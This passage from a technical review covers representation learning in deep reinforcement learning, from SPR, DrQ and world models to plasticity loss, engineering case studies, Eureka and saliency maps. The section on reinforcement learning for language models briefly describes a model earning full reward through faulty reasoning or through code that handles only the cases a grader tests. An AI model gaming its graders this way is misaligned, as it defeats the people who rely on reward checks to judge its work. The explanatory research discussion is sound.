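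*Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues, 2020) introduced SPR, which, unlike a static comparison, teaches the encoder about what happens next. SPR uses the current features and the actions taken to predict the features of the next five observations. A slowly updated copy of the encoder supplies the targets, and the loss is lower when predicted and actual features point in the same direction. After 100,000 steps of play, about two hours, SPR reached a median of 41.5 per cent of the human score on 26 Atari games, 55 per cent higher than the previous best.

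Another approach trains distances between features to match the bisimulation metric. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, draw pairs of observations from the replay memory and minimise

(‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γW(Pᵢ, Pⱼ))²

Here z is the feature vector, r the reward, W the Wasserstein distance, and P a learned model's prediction of the next features. This agent performed well when the researchers replaced the plain backgrounds of simulated robot tasks with video of traffic. But Tomar, Mishra and colleagues (2021) found in *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* that a simple baseline that predicts rewards and next features could also learn useful representations, without a distance metric, contrastive loss or image augmentation.

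### Random shifts and a controlled comparison

Image augmentation alters the training images but keeps the usual loss. *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus, 2020) introduced an agent called DrQ, which adds a four-pixel border to each 84 × 84 image and then cuts out a random 84 × 84 window, giving 81 possible positions. DrQ makes two shifted copies and averages their Q-values. Because the same value has to fit many versions of an image, an agent with little data may be less likely to attach that value to accidental details of one version. Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020) reported similar benefits from RAD, which simply trains on augmented images.

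CURL also uses random crops, so its success could come from the contrastive loss, the cropping or both. Li, Shang and colleagues (2022), in *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?*, tried to separate the two effects. They trained agents with the actor-critic method SAC on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies and mechanisms with scores from 0 to 1,000. Each agent had 100,000 steps of experience, with ten runs per task. The table shows some of their scores and six-task averages calculated from their results.

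| Agent | Image augmentation | Cheetah run | Walker walk | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | None | 121 | 100 | 160 |
| SAC | Crop from 88 × 88 | 355 | 192 | 482 |
| SAC | Crop from 100 × 100 | 172 | 422 | 513 |
| With SimSiam loss | Crop from 100 × 100 | 1 | 34 | 44 |
| With reconstruction loss | Crop from 100 × 100 | 292 | 403 | 497 |
| With CURL's loss | Crop from 100 × 100 | 215 | 443 | 524 |
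| With reward prediction | Crop from 100 × 100 | 302 | 522 | 579 |
| With DINO loss | Crop from 100 × 100 | 198 | 415 | 638 |
| RAD | Mostly random translation | 388 | 522 | 666 |
| DrQ | Random shift | 360 | 524 | 690 |

SimSiam and DINO train an encoder to give matching outputs for altered copies of an image, without using other images as negative examples. Cropping the images more than tripled plain SAC's average score, and adding CURL's loss to SAC with cropping gave almost no further improvement. Of 19 agents with auxiliary losses, 11 did not improve on SAC with the same crop.

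Li and colleagues conclude that auxiliary losses bring no meaningful improvement over augmentation alone, but their results support the narrower claim that no single loss beat DrQ or RAD, which used augmentations better suited to these tasks. DINO and reward prediction did better than SAC with the same crop, though results varied widely between runs.

Combining losses also helped only a little. One evolutionary search tuned the weights of six losses by training agents on the cheetah task. It took about 3,750 training runs, with 50 candidates in each of 15 generations and five runs per candidate. A later version that searched on all six tasks at once did slightly better than RAD but worse than DrQ.

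The results differed outside these six tasks. On seven Atari games, the crops that CURL uses made a version of Rainbow worse, and only a reconstruction loss clearly improved it. On a real robot arm reaching for a cube, SAC learned nothing useful without augmentation, but with the plain 100 × 100 crop it did better than CURL, DrQ and the evolved combination. All these experiments used little data and trained the encoder on both losses together, so they are weaker evidence about long training or pretrained encoders.

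### World models

A latent world model predicts how features change in response to actions, so an agent can practise on predicted experience as well as on the real task. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues described the best-known current example, DreamerV3, in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (*Nature*, 2025). Its encoder turns each image into a set of discrete features. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, predicts the next features before the next image arrives. Training combines:

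- a prediction loss for reconstructing the image, the reward and whether the episode continues
- a dynamics loss, which moves the predicted features towards the encoded ones
- a representation loss, with a smaller weight, which moves the encoded features towards the predicted ones and so makes them easier to predict

DreamerV3 trains an actor and a critic entirely on sequences that its world model generates. With the same settings for every task, it learned more than 150 tasks and was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human examples.

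Hafner and colleagues found that their agent's performance fell much more when they stopped the reconstruction loss from training its features than when they stopped the reward and value predictions from doing so. MuZero learned strong features without reconstruction, but it trained on far more data and had targets from search. Reconstruction may matter most when an agent has little experience, because each image provides thousands of targets.

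Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether an agent could benefit from learning a world model without ever generating experience from it. They started from a result about fixed linear features. Suppose one agent learns values by TD, and another fits linear models of the reward and the next features, then calculates values from those models. Both arrive at the same weights. The value error is also at most

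1/(1 − γ) × (largest reward error + a multiple of the error in predicting the next features)

At γ = 0.99, if features predict the next features exactly and rewards to within 0.001, the value estimates are off by at most 0.1. Features that predict rewards and the next features well should therefore be good for estimating value.

Their agent, MR.Q, uses this idea with a deep network. Its encoder learns to predict the reward, the next features and the end of the episode over five steps. The value and policy networks take the encoder's features as input, but their losses do not change the encoder. MR.Q therefore does not learn end to end, although learning to predict reward still shapes its features.

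Fujimoto and colleagues tested MR.Q in 118 environments with the same settings. It had the best average score on the Control Suite, both when learning from images and when learning from state variables, and came second to a specialised agent on five other locomotion tasks. On Atari it averaged 254 per cent of the human score, compared with 374 per cent for DreamerV3, whose model has 40 times as many parameters.

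They also trained the encoder end to end on the value loss instead of the predictive losses. The average score on the Control Suite fell by about 190 points with state variables and 70 with images, and the Atari average fell by 78 percentage points. The predictive losses were useful even when the input was already a list of meaningful numbers. Replacing the nonlinear value network with a weighted sum of the features lowered the average more in every group of tasks, so the features did not fit the linear theory closely.

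### Pixels compared with state variables

An agent in a simulator can receive state variables, such as joint angles and velocities, instead of images. Comparing agents trained on each kind of input shows how much performance an agent loses by having to learn its own visual features. Around 2020, this loss seemed close to disappearing. The CURL paper claimed that its method nearly matched agents trained on state variables, and in tests by Li and colleagues, DrQ's average score was more than four times that of SAC without augmentation.

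Fujimoto and colleagues used a broader set of 28 Control Suite tasks, with 500,000 steps of experience for both kinds of input. PPO, a policy-gradient method from 2017, is an older baseline, and TD-MPC2 plans with a latent world model.

| Agent | State variables | Images | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 254 | 110 | 43% |
| DreamerV3 | 530 | 463 | 87% |
| TD-MPC2 | 783 | 492 | 63% |
| MR.Q | 835 | 602 | 72% |

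DreamerV3 kept the largest share partly because it did badly on the hardest tasks with either input. MR.Q scored at most 20 points lower from images than from state variables in half of the tasks, and sometimes scored higher. Eight tasks account for about four-fifths of its total gap: four with a simulated dog, three with a humanoid and one with a swimming fish. MR.Q averaged 731 from state variables and 63 from images on these eight, compared with 877 and 817 on the other 20.

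A small image may hide some limbs of a complicated body, so part of this gap could come from missing information. Some of the state variables are also hand-engineered features. For the humanoid, they include the height of the head, which is also used to calculate the reward for standing. An agent that learns from images has to discover this measurement as well as learn to balance.

More experience can close some of the gap. Yarats, Fergus and colleagues (2021) reported in *Mastering Visual Continuous Control* that DrQ-v2, a successor to DrQ, learned from images to make the humanoid walk, using about 30 million frames. The comparison by Fujimoto and colleagues stopped at one million.

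### How features deteriorate

Learned features can get worse while the agent is still training. One sign is that many of them come to carry the same information. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They put the features of many observations in a matrix, one row per observation, and calculated its singular values, which show how much the features vary along each independent direction. The effective rank is the smallest number of singular values that add up to at least 99 per cent of the total of all of them. If four features give singular values of 90, 9, 0.9 and 0.1, the effective rank is 2, because the features vary almost entirely along two directions.

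Kumar and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on Atari games and simulated control tasks, using both stored and newly collected data. The effective rank of the learned features often fell during training, and scores fell with it. More updates per step of experience sped up the decline. The rank did not collapse in this way when they trained the network to predict actual returns, which suggests that bootstrapping is a cause. A penalty that kept the largest and smallest singular values closer together raised the rank and often the score.

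However, low rank does not reliably predict bad performance. In *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*, Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) varied the learning rate, activation function and other settings much more widely. The link between rank and score appeared only in some settings and disappeared in the larger comparison. Some reduction in rank is also desirable, because a good encoder discards irrelevant details.

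Another measure identifies units that have almost stopped responding. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) scored each unit by dividing its average absolute activation by the average for its layer. A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ. For example, a unit that averages 0.02 in a layer that averages 1 is dormant at τ = 0.025. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every observation receives no corrections, so it is likely to keep outputting zero.

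In DQN agents, the share of dormant units grew throughout training, and grew faster when the agents made more updates per step. Sokar and colleagues found the same growth when an agent learned from a fixed set of data, so changes in what the agent sees cannot fully explain it. In an image classification test, dormant units became less common when the labels stayed fixed and more common when the researchers kept changing the labels, much as DQN's targets constantly change.

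Removing the dormant units left an agent's current performance almost unchanged. The harm comes later, when the network has fewer working units to learn something new with. The proposed remedy, ReDo, regularly gives dormant units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so the agent's behaviour hardly changes at first. Across 17 Atari games, ReDo reduced dormancy and prevented much of DQN's collapse under frequent updates.

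### Loss of plasticity

Plasticity is a network's ability to keep learning from new data. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured it in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024) by training one network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of ImageNet photographs apart. With some settings, accuracy reached 89 per cent on early tasks but fell to 77 per cent by the 2,000th, about the same as a linear model's. The later tasks were no harder, so the network had become worse at learning.

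They found a similar decline in a simulated four-legged robot trained with PPO, where the floor friction changed every two million steps. When friction stayed constant, performance rose for the first few million steps and then also fell. The problem therefore doesn't require a changing environment, since an agent's improvement changes its data and its targets.

Dohare and colleagues proposed continual backpropagation, which continually replaces a very small number of little-used units. It ranks each unit by its typical activation multiplied by the size of its outgoing weights, so it can also replace an active unit that has little effect on the next layer. This method maintained accuracy over thousands of tasks. Penalising large weights also helped, but some standard techniques, including dropout, made the loss of plasticity worse.

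A cruder remedy is to reset part of the network and let it relearn from the replay memory. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) showed why this can work in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent 100,000 times on its first 100 steps of experience, then let it continue normally, and it never recovered. But a new agent learned well from the data the first agent had collected, so the problem was in the network. Periodic resets improved agents on both Atari and the Control Suite. Scores drop after each reset, which would be a problem for a robot that has to keep working.

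These measures have since entered practical use. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to align crystals using the patterns of spots made by scattered X-rays. They used DrM, an algorithm that counts units as dormant at a threshold of 0.025 and moves the network's weights part of the way towards random values every 20,000 steps. The agent converged to a 100 per cent success rate in simulation and then aligned real crystals. This shows that the method is workable, but other parts of the system, including a reward based on the angle to the target, could also account for much of the success.

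### Larger encoders

Making a network larger usually helps in image classification, but for years it often made deep reinforcement learning worse. Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) overcame this in *Bigger, Better, Faster* by combining an encoder four times wider than usual with SPR's predictive loss, regular resets and weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update. The larger encoder worked only in this combination. After two hours of play, their agent beat the human score on average across 26 Atari games.

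*Mind the GAP!* (Sokar and Castro, 2025) traces the difficulty of getting better performance from larger encoders to the connection between the convolutional layers and the next layer. In the 2013 DQN, this connection takes 2,592 numbers, one for each filter at each position, and needs about 664,000 weights to turn them into 256 features. A wider encoder makes the connection even larger. Sokar and Castro instead averaged each filter's output over the whole image, an operation called global average pooling. For DQN, this would leave 32 numbers and about 8,000 weights. With this change, larger encoders improved performance without the more complicated methods used in earlier work.

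Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) made the same change in *Impoola* and tested it on Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. It improved results most in games where the view does not follow the agent's character. In those games the character can appear anywhere on the screen, and pooling gives the same response wherever the character is. The drawback is that averaging discards where a filter responded, so the network has to encode any position that matters in some other way. Levine and colleagues' robot network instead kept only the positions, because its task depended on them.

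Changes to the encoder can matter as much as a new learning algorithm. In *Hadamax Encoding*, Kooi, Yang and François-Lavet (2025) kept PQN's algorithm and settings but replaced its encoder with one that multiplies the outputs of parallel layers and keeps the largest value in each small region. Performance across 57 Atari games rose by 80 per cent. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* that layer normalisation combined with weight decay preserved plasticity well, and MR.Q's encoder uses both.

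### The assumptions behind auxiliary losses and augmentation

Every one of these additions tells the network something about which differences between observations matter.

| Addition | Assumption | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random shift | A small shift of the image does not change the right action | Precise work with a fixed camera |
| Pixel control | Large visual changes mark important events | Flickering or moving backgrounds |
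| Contrastive loss | Different observations need different features | Screens that differ only in decoration |
| Image reconstruction | Everything visible is worth keeping | A small ball in a detailed scene |
| Predicting the next features | Useful features help predict what follows | Important events that are unpredictable |

Randomly shifting the image suits Pong because the ball and paddle move together, so the distance between them stays the same. It would be riskier for the robot that Levine and colleagues trained, because its camera was fixed and an object's position in the image indicated where the arm should go, often to within a few millimetres. The assumption that position doesn't matter can be slightly wrong without doing harm. Oppliger and colleagues used this augmentation with a four-pixel border, although the position of a diffraction pattern helps show how far to turn the crystal.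 The error was probably tolerable because their agent only had to get within five degrees of the target.

More specific objectives need more specific assumptions. For example, Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues' method for separating controllable variables requires an action that lets the environment change on its own, and works best when each action affects few variables. Many games meet these conditions, but a walking robot is a harder case because moving one joint can shift the whole body.

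Most of these assumptions are much weaker than a formula for the distance between ball and paddle, and people can reuse them across many tasks. Researchers reintroduce task-specific knowledge mainly when they choose among them. In the tests by Li and colleagues, cropping from 88 × 88 instead of 100 × 100 doubled SAC's score on the cheetah task and more than halved it on the walker task. A researcher who tries both and keeps the better one has used information about the task without writing any feature. Echchahed and Castro note that augmentation does not learn a representation directly, so the designer still has to choose which changes the agent should ignore.

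This tuning can be modest, since MR.Q worked with the same losses and settings across all 118 environments. People still chose a convolutional encoder for images and a different one for state variables, and they kept the usual Atari preprocessing. The best loss also varied between groups of tasks. Training MR.Q to predict rewards with a plain squared error slightly raised its average on the five locomotion tasks but lowered it by 79 percentage points on Atari.

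## Case studies of what engineers still specify

Each of MR.Q's environments came with its observations, actions and rewards already defined. Engineers who build an agent for a new game or machine have to define these themselves. Four detailed accounts describe this work:

- Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, present OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at a video game where two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base.
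- Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a controller for TCV, a Swiss tokamak. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine for fusion research that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic coils.
- Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, report that their drone, Swift, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions.
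- Oppliger and colleagues built the crystal-alignment agent, which turns real crystals with a robot arm.

The table sorts their design choices by the seven entry points for domain knowledge.

| Entry point | OpenAI Five | Plasma controller | Swift | Crystal alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | About 16,000 numbers describing units, items and terrain | About 90 magnetic and current readings, plus the targets | Estimated state of the drone, from a separate perception system | 84 × 84 images redrawn from detected spots |
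| Actions | Moves, attacks and abilities; scripts buy items | Voltages for 19 coils, 10,000 times a second | Total thrust and rates of rotation | Two rotations of up to 10° each |
| Architecture | Large network with memory, and input layers matched to the game's objects | Small, fast policy; larger critic with memory | Two-layer policy | Convolutional encoder adapted from the 2013 DQN |
| Reward | 21 weighted events and quantities | Closeness to targets for shape, position and current | Progress to the next gate, and keeping it in view | Reduction in the angle to the target, plus a bonus |
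| Simulator | The real game, with 17 of 117 heroes and randomised starts | Plasma physics, with noise and delays fitted to measurements | Flight physics, corrected with data from real flights | X-ray diffraction, with random errors added |
| Data | Games against itself and its past versions | Simulated runs from states reconstructed from past experiments | Simulated flights | 200,000 to 300,000 simulated steps |
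| Tuning | Several settings changed by hand during training | Design of the critic, number of parallel simulators | Further training after the simulator was corrected | Step size, tolerance, range of starting angles |

### Inputs that people prepared

At each step, OpenAI Five received the position, health, attack speed and other properties of up to 189 units instead of the screen image. Berner and colleagues chose these inputs because they wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and because rendering every training frame would have multiplied the computation many times over. Some of the inputs were hand-engineered features, such as the distance from the agent's hero to each unit and the number of units between two heroes. A script also estimated when incoming projectiles would land. The team did not test whether the agent needed the few inputs calculated separately for each hero.

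Swift, a drone-racing system, relies even more on conventional engineering. One program estimates the drone's motion from its camera and motion sensors. A convolutional network finds the corners of the racing gates in the image, and the system compares them with a map of the track to estimate the drone's position. A Kalman filter, a standard method for merging uncertain measurements, then combines the two estimates. The policy, which learned to fly the drone through reinforcement learning, receives only the combined estimate and does not process images.

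The plasma controller is the clearest case of learned features replacing engineered ones. Conventional controllers estimate the plasma's shape from magnetic readings in real time and feed the estimate to several separate control loops, which engineers must design so that they don't interfere with each other. Degrave and colleagues replaced the estimator and the loops with one network that sets every coil's voltage from the readings and the targets. In a basic test on the real machine, the plasma's boundary was on average within about 0.75 cm of its target.

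Oppliger and colleagues' agent learns its own visual features, but people wrote several of the steps around it. The researchers describe it as learning from raw pixels, without access to crystallography or diffraction theory. Before an experimental image reaches the network, however, software filters out noise, finds the bright spots and redraws them as dots of a fixed size. The simulator draws its spots the same way, so real and simulated images look alike. During training, the simulator ends each episode when the crystal is within five degrees of the target. On the real machine, a second network trained on 48,000 labelled patterns determines when to stop. A standard line-detection algorithm can then reduce the remaining error to less than a degree.

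### From features to rewards

In the Pong example, an engineer removed the distance feature and then used the same distance in a reward bonus. Something similar happened in the crystal system. If d is the angle between the crystal and the nearest target orientation, the reward at step t is

R = 100(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ)/(d₀√t)

Suppose the crystal starts 40 degrees from the target. The agent earns 100 × 10/40 = 25 points if its first turn brings the crystal 10 degrees closer, and 12.5 points for the same improvement on the fourth turn. It earns another 100 points if it reaches the target within 50 steps.

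The angle d would have made an excellent hand-made feature, but on a real crystal someone would have to work it out from the diffraction pattern before every turn. In the simulator d is known exactly, so it can be used in the reward during training, and the agent doesn't need it afterwards. Some knowledge is therefore easier to supply through the reward than as a feature. Similarly, the plasma controller's reward uses the shape of the plasma during training, and nobody has to calculate that shape while the controller runs.

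Designing the reward can take substantial work. Degrave and colleagues convert the error in each target into a quality score between 0 and 1 and combine the scores, in some cases with a geometric mean. If the position scores 0.9 and the shape 0.1, the geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. Raising the shape score to 0.2 lifts the mean to 0.42, while raising the position score to 1 lifts it only to 0.32. The agent therefore gains most by improving its lowest score, whereas an ordinary average would reward both improvements equally.

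OpenAI Five's reward had 21 entries, which Berner and colleagues chose at the start of the project from their own familiarity with the game. Winning was worth 5 points, destroying a barracks 6, and each unit of gold 0.006. Early in a game, 1,000 gold was therefore worth about 6 points, more than victory. Killing an enemy hero carried a penalty of 0.6 because the gold and experience from the kill already brought a large reward. Three further rules adjusted the totals:

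- Each hero's reward fell by the average reward of the enemy team, so that one side's gain was the other's loss.
- All rewards except the one for winning shrank by 40 per cent for every ten minutes of play, because heroes grow stronger and would otherwise earn most of their reward late in the game.
- A setting called team spirit, τ, mixed each hero's own reward ρᵢ with the team's average ρ̄, giving (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄. Training began with a low τ, so that each hero could learn from the results of its own actions, and later raised it.

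Swift's reward for keeping the next gate in view compensates for a weakness in its perception system, which estimates position less accurately when no gate is visible. In some manoeuvres, the policy still learned to face the next gate later than human pilots do, probably because it could rely on its other sensors for a while.

### Tests of simpler rewards

Berner and colleagues trained a smaller agent with a reward only for winning or losing, and extended its time horizon from three minutes to an hour. It learned much more slowly than an agent with the detailed reward, but it reached a skill rating of 155, compared with about 100 for a program of hand-written rules. The version that beat the world champions had a rating of 254, and an agent rated 8.3 points above its opponent wins about 80 per cent of games. The detailed reward was not necessary for competent play, but nobody ran the simpler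 version at full scale, so it is unknown whether an agent could reach champion level without it.

In the crystal task, Oppliger and colleagues replaced the angle-based reward with a penalty of 1 per step and a bonus of 100 for success. The agent learned more slowly but eventually performed just as well. This task is easier to explore than Dota 2 because even random turns should sometimes bring a crystal within five degrees of a target.

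Some additions to a reward turn out to be unnecessary. Early versions of OpenAI Five kept all five heroes together in one part of the map, so they missed resources elsewhere. The team assigned heroes to areas and subtracted 0.15 points from the reward for every second a hero spent in the wrong one. A later ablation showed that this had made little difference.

A poor reward can do more harm than a poor feature, because an agent can learn to give a useless feature a weight of zero but cannot ignore a term in the reward it is trained to maximize. An accidental finding suggests that OpenAI Five's reward did not quite match the goal of winning. While repairing a failed modification, a team member found that setting 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero raised its win rate against the unmodified version to about 55 per cent. Berner and colleagues believe that training missed this improvement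 because it barely changed the shaped reward.

Leaving things out of a reward can also have surprising effects. When Degrave and colleagues rewarded only the plasma's position and current, the controller produced a less elongated plasma, which removed a vertical instability it would otherwise have had to correct. This solution was sensible, but the same freedom would be dangerous if the designers had forgotten a limit that the machine must respect. The researchers therefore ended simulated runs, with a large penalty, whenever the controller broke limits such as the maximum coil current.

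*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey by Booth and others on how rewards are designed. Of the reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners surveyed, 92 per cent said they designed rewards by manual trial and error, and 89 per cent said their rewards were suboptimal. These are self-reports, so they show that the practice is widespread but not how much harm it does.

### Knowledge built into the simulator

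The three physical systems learned mostly or entirely in simulation, and their simulators contain much of the scientific knowledge that is not built into the policies. The plasma simulator solves equations for the balance between magnetic force and pressure. Degrave and colleagues used experimental data to set its sensor noise and delays, and to choose ranges for properties they could not measure directly, such as the plasma's electrical resistance. They varied these properties between training runs so that the controller would work across the whole range.

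The designers also knew of a hardware fault that the simulator left out. When the current in a coil changes direction, the power supply can get stuck at zero if the controller commands too little voltage. They added a reward term that discouraged currents near zero, and the controller learned to apply more voltage when the current changed direction.

Kaufmann and colleagues used real flight data to correct the simulator in which they trained Swift, their drone-racing system. A policy trained in the original simulator flew the real drone while a motion-capture system recorded its true position. The team modelled the differences between predicted and actual flight, and between the drone's estimated and true position, then added both to the simulator and continued training. These corrections were specific to the drone, the track and its surroundings. Swift's perception system can fail if the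 lighting changes, whereas human pilots cope well.

Engineers can also alter a simulated world to make a skill easier to discover. In Dota 2, a powerful creature called Roshan killed OpenAI Five's heroes early in training, and by the time they were strong enough to win, the agent had learned to avoid it. Berner and colleagues randomised Roshan's health so that in some games even an inexperienced agent could kill it. They had to know that Roshan was worth fighting, but they didn't have to tell the agent how to fight it.

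The crystal system's performance depended heavily on which examples people put into the simulator. Oppliger and colleagues trained an agent to find one particular orientation in simple cubic crystals. It went to a different orientation about 78 per cent of the time on face-centred cubic crystals, whose patterns lack some of the spots, and almost always on body-centred cubic crystals. Training on a mixture of all three structures solved the problem, but the designers had to know that these structures exist and matter.

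### Reward code written by a language model

Ma and colleagues tried to automate reward design with Eureka, a system that uses the language model GPT-4. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that defines the available variables.
2. It writes 16 candidate reward functions as computer code.
3. Each working candidate trains an agent, and a separate fitness function scores how well that agent does the task.
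4. GPT-4 receives the best candidate with a summary of how each term in the reward changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

Each search repeats this cycle for five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, producing up to 400 candidates per task. In one example, a robot hand must rotate an object it is holding. GPT-4's first draft added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, which would encourage the hand to keep away from the object. A revision replaced this with a term that grows as the fingertip gets closer, and added a term for how fast the object spins.

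Eureka, which uses GPT-4 to write reward functions, produced better rewards than humans on 83 per cent of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52 per cent. The human rewards were written by the researchers who designed the tasks, and the training settings had been tuned to suit them, which favoured the human rewards. But Eureka's rewards were selected from hundreds of candidates using the same fitness function that measured the final results. The test therefore compared a large automated search with one published reward per task, and does not show that GPT-4's first attempts are better than an expert's.

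People also still supplied the fitness function, the measure of success that Eureka turns into a reward an agent can learn from. For the 20 two-handed tasks, this was a test of whether the agent had succeeded, which is much easier to write than a detailed reward. A fitness function would be harder to write for a task such as driving, where success involves safety, comfort and speed together. Eureka also needs a simulator fast enough to train hundreds of agents, and variables such as fingertip positions that someone has already defined.

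### Effort, ablations and unpublished failures

These accounts describe what people specified better than they measure how much work it took. Degrave and colleagues claim that their approach notably reduces the effort needed to produce new plasma shapes. Their best evidence is an experiment that held two separate plasmas in the machine at once. They had to change only the simulated starting conditions and the reward, whereas they expected a conventional design to need new estimators, coil programmes and control settings. The reduction is plausible, but they did not time engineers using both methods, and it comes only after the work of building the simulator and fitting it to the machine.

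OpenAI Five offers an unusual estimate of how much computation goes into finding a design. Over ten months, the team changed the agent or its environment more than twenty times while training continued. It then trained a new agent from scratch with the final design, which took two months and about a fifth of the computation used for the original. The new agent won over 98 per cent of its games against the original. Much of the original computation had therefore gone into training with designs that the team later changed. This estimate excludes people's time, which may have cost more than the computation.

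Researchers never tested most components of these systems separately. Berner and colleagues say they settled many details, including some large ones, for historical reasons or after preliminary investigations, because full experiments were too expensive. A component's presence in a successful system is therefore weak evidence that the system needed it, as the penalty for leaving an assigned area showed.

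Published systems are also mostly successes. An engineering team that tries to learn from camera images, fails and returns to hand-made features has little reason to publish the attempt. This could make learned features look more reliable than they are. Successful projects could also make shaped rewards look more necessary than they are, because teams rarely go back and simplify a design that already works. Four systems are too few to estimate either effect.

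### Reinforcement learning on pretrained language models

Reinforcement learning on a language model starts with a model that has already learned to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a vast amount of mostly human text. Most of the features it needs to understand a question or write a program come from this pretraining, whereas DQN had to learn its features from random weights while it was also learning to play.

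For a language model, the observation is the text so far, and each action adds a word or part of one. The reward usually comes from a grader, which may be a program that checks the final answer or another model trained on people's judgements. Suppose the model writes ten answers to a mathematics problem and three are correct. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.3. A policy-gradient method can use this average as the expected return, which gives each correct answer an advantage of 0.7 and each wrong one −0.3. Training then makes the three correct answers more likely.

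If all ten answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with a one in a thousand chance of solving the problem would produce at least one correct answer in only about 1 per cent of batches of ten. Pretraining therefore has to make success reasonably likely before the reward can help, and people have to choose problems that are neither too hard nor too easy for the model.

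Eureka gives some idea of how much knowledge pretraining can supply. Ma and colleagues did not train GPT-4 on their robot tasks, and both collections of tasks came out around or after its training data cutoff. Yet in every environment, at least one of its first 16 reward functions ran without errors. GPT-4 had learned about hands and objects from text that people wrote for other purposes. This domain knowledge enters through the data, and the same data can serve thousands of tasks.

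Engineers then supply task-specific knowledge mainly through their choice of problems and graders. If a program checks only the final number in a calculation, a model that reaches it through a faulty argument receives the same reward as one that reasons correctly. Similarly, a model can earn full marks for code that handles only the cases the grader tests. Writing more tests or checking each step of an argument can reduce these errors, but both require someone who knows what a good answer in that field looks like.

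## Inspection of trained networks

Engineers can explain every input and reward term they write for an agent, but the features a deep agent learns have no labels. Researchers have to work out after training what each feature responds to and whether it affects the agent's choices.

### Saliency maps of Atari agents

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps by blurring a small patch of the current frame, running the network again and measuring the change:

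S = ½‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

Here, I is the original frame, I′ is the blurred one, and u is the list of action scores before the softmax. Suppose a Pong agent gives "up", "down" and "stay" the scores 2, 0.5 and 0.5, and blurring the ball changes them to 1, 1.5 and 0.5. The saliency of that patch is ½(1 + 1 + 0) = 1. If blurring an empty corner changes one score by 0.1, the saliency there is 0.005. Repeating this every five pixels gives a saliency map for the policy, and doing the same with the value estimate gives a second map.

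Under this measure, a blur that raised all three scores by 1 would have a saliency of 1.5 but leave the action probabilities unchanged. Greydanus and colleagues still used the scores because they gave sharper maps.

Their Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. From watching it play, they thought the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. But the maps showed that, while the agent lined up the shot, its choices depended on its own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked because the game was deterministic, and that it had overfitted to this opponent.

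The blur affects only the current frame, so another possible explanation is that the network's memory still held the ball's course from earlier frames. Playing the agent against a different opponent would have helped to decide between the two explanations, but Greydanus and colleagues did not report such a test.

The researchers tested the method on agents with a known flaw. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, which showed some agents the move an expert agent would probably choose. A control group received random hints. Both groups learned to imitate the expert and scored at least as well as humans, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. The method's maps clearly distinguished the two groups, because only the first relied on the hints.

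The maps also helped non-experts. When 31 students watched one agent of each kind play Breakout, 35.5 per cent picked the control agent as the more robust. After watching the same videos with saliency maps, 58.1 per cent did, a difference of seven students. Everyone saw the maps second, so some of the difference may come from watching the videos twice.

The agents played Ms. Pac-Man badly, and the maps suggested that several partly trained agents were not tracking the ghosts. The researchers therefore checked the reward and found that being caught by a ghost earned zero instead of a penalty.

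### Saliency explanations put to the test

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed how other researchers used saliency maps. Of the 90 papers it covered, 11 made claims about agents based on saliency, 46 claims in total. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

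Atrey and colleagues then used Toybox to test three explanations. Toybox is a version of some Atari games that lets researchers change the game's state directly. Moving an object in Toybox produces a normal screen, whereas blurring can produce an image that the game would never show.

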